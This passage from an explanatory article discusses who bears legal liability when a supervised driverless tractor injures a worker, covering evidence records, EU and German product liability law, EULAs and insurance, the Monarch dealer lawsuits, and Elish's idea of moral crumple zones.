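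**Somebody disabled a safeguard.** If the farmer had taped over a side camera that kept triggering false stops, the farmer would be much more clearly at fault, and some states let workers sue an employer who deliberately removed a safety guard. But manufacturers also have to plan for foreseeable misuse. Robertson describes tests in which some cars' driver-assistance systems kept working when the driver-facing camera was covered and others did not. A tractor that runs with a blocked camera has the same weakness as the cars whose systems kept working. If the dealer had switched the camera off during a repair, the claim would shift to the dealer.

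### What the records could prove

Most of these disputes depend on records that the worker doesn't have. The likely holders of those records, listed below, are inferred from how the systems work, and a contract could give the records to someone else.

| Record | What it could establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Field boundary and its date | Whether the farmer had updated the map since somebody laid the pipe | Farmer, through the manufacturer's software |
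| Detections and software version | What the system reported before and after the restart | Manufacturer |
| Pictures sent for review | What the reviewer could have seen | Manufacturer or reviewer's employer |
| Reviewer's answer and timing | Who approved the restart, how quickly, and whether a colleague disagreed | Reviewer's employer |
| Alert history | When the alert reached the phone and whether the farmer opened it | Manufacturer, and the farmer's phone |
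| Installation and repair notes | Who last adjusted or switched off a camera | Dealer |

Pictures can mislead a jury because people who know that a worker was beside the pipe will find him much more easily than the reviewer did. A fairer test would mix the five pictures with others and show them to trained reviewers who don't know about the accident. An expert could also run the original camera data through the same version of the software, if the manufacturer had kept both.

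John Deere's *Privacy Notice* (2018) says customers can use account permissions to control other people's access to their data. Dealers may see machine data to support the customer. But control over an account doesn't give the farmer the reviewer's notes or the manufacturer's internal test results.

In the United States, the worker's lawyer can demand documents once the case has begun, and should write earlier to ask the companies to preserve them. The code may still be a trade secret, and experts are expensive. Some evidence may never have existed. Robertson cites litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, in which the court recognised that a specific defect was hard to prove because the software didn't record its own failures.

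The Directive gives European claimants more help by letting anyone with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, the German bill covered test material, monitoring data and documents that the defendant would first have to compile. A&O Shearman reports that the final German act also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as software and service providers. A court could therefore order the reviewing contractor to disclose evidence even if the worker sued only the manufacturer. However, the court doesn't presume a defect if a third party refuses, and third parties can withhold their own trade secrets.

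### What contracts and insurance can change

John Deere's older *Embedded Software EULA* (2016) contains limits on liability and an arbitration clause. It purports to bind the customer, any company the customer acts for and that company's employees. John Deere says the licence for its G5 display takes effect when somebody activates or uses the display. A hired driver could therefore accept the terms without thinking of this as signing a contract.

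Such terms may prevent a farmer from recovering lost income. They are much less likely to defeat the claim of a worker who never agreed to them, regardless of any licence terms about employees. In Europe, the Directive forbids contracts that limit an injured person's right to compensation from the manufacturer.

Sabanto assigns the supervisor's duty most explicitly, warning that the supervisor is responsible for a remote restart. In court, the warning would help show that the supervisor knew what to check, but not that the video was good enough to check it. The warning also can't take away the worker's claim against Sabanto for a defect. At most, the contract could make the farm reimburse Sabanto.

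Insurers don't seem to have published conditions for supervising driverless tractors. Reed Smith advises companies to recheck their product, cyber and technology cover, including exclusions and promises to reimburse business partners. A farmer should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the farm's policy covers a tractor with nobody aboard, and whether it still pays if a remote reviewer ordered the restart or the farmer departed from the manual. Otherwise the farmer may find out only after an accident, while two insurers dispute which of them should pay.

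### The Monarch lawsuits

The known court cases over driverless tractors concern money rather than injuries. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealer, sued Monarch in September 2025 over ten tractors it had bought for nearly $800,000. It alleges that Monarch described them as fully autonomous and "not limited by location or time" (Farm Equipment, *Electric Tractor Innovator Monarch Tractors Is Sued by Dealer, Lays Off Staff*). The claims are for breach of contract and warranty, and the case moved from state to federal court, according to EVMagz. A Washington farm-supply store brought a similar case in Seattle that December (Adlin, 2025, *Monarch Overhyped 'Driver-Optional' Tractors, Ex-Dealer Says*).

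These dealers have to prove what Monarch promised and that the tractors didn't do it, but not that the tractors were dangerous. A tractor may break a sales promise without hurting anyone, for example if it can't move without a driver, and a tractor that works all night as advertised may still run somebody over. A win for Burks would therefore be weak evidence about whether Monarch's perception system was safe, and would not determine who must supervise it.

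The two kinds of case can still affect each other. A manufacturer's sales claims could become evidence in an injury case if they led a farmer to trust the machine too much. Robertson encourages customers to bring warranty and fraud claims because such claims make manufacturers pay for exaggeration before anyone gets hurt.

Monarch's business faltered in late 2025, and Farm Equipment's *Monarch Tractor's Collapse Exposes Dealer Risks and a Channel in Crisis* describes the trouble this caused its dealers. An injured worker could also lose out, because even a strong claim against an insolvent manufacturer may be worth very little. American law may then let the worker sue the dealer. In Europe, the Directive allows member states to compensate people who can't collect from an insolvent manufacturer, but doesn't require it.

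### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest person, however little control they had. It compares this person to a car's crumple zone, because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as the crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading.

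She applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

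Elish writes about public blame in America, not legal liability, and she gives a counterexample herself. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the software, partly because investigators had months to find the fault before the public heard about it. Robertson also describes an experiment in which sitting judges assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, and awarded more compensation when it caused the crash, so courts can err in the other direction too. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and 33% to Tesla.

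A common reply to Elish is that supervisors do have control, because they choose when and where to use the machine. This is largely right for the farmer in the accident, who chose the field and the hour and could have prevented the injury with one phone call to the worker. It is fair to hold the farmer responsible for those decisions, even though nobody could expect the farmer to stop the tractor in the last few seconds.

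The reply doesn't work for the reviewer, who didn't choose the field, the hour or the pictures the tractor sent. It also doesn't work for a hired supervisor if a manager decides which tractors run. The reviewer is also the easiest person to blame, because the log contains one approval with a name and a time, while the decisions that limited the reviewer to five pictures may be scattered across years of design documents.

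The reviewer's one real choice was to refuse the restart, and how free that choice was depends on the employer. If reviewers regularly answered "unclear" and the company sent somebody to look each time, it is reasonable to blame a reviewer who guessed. If the company counted those answers against reviewers, most of the blame belongs to the company.
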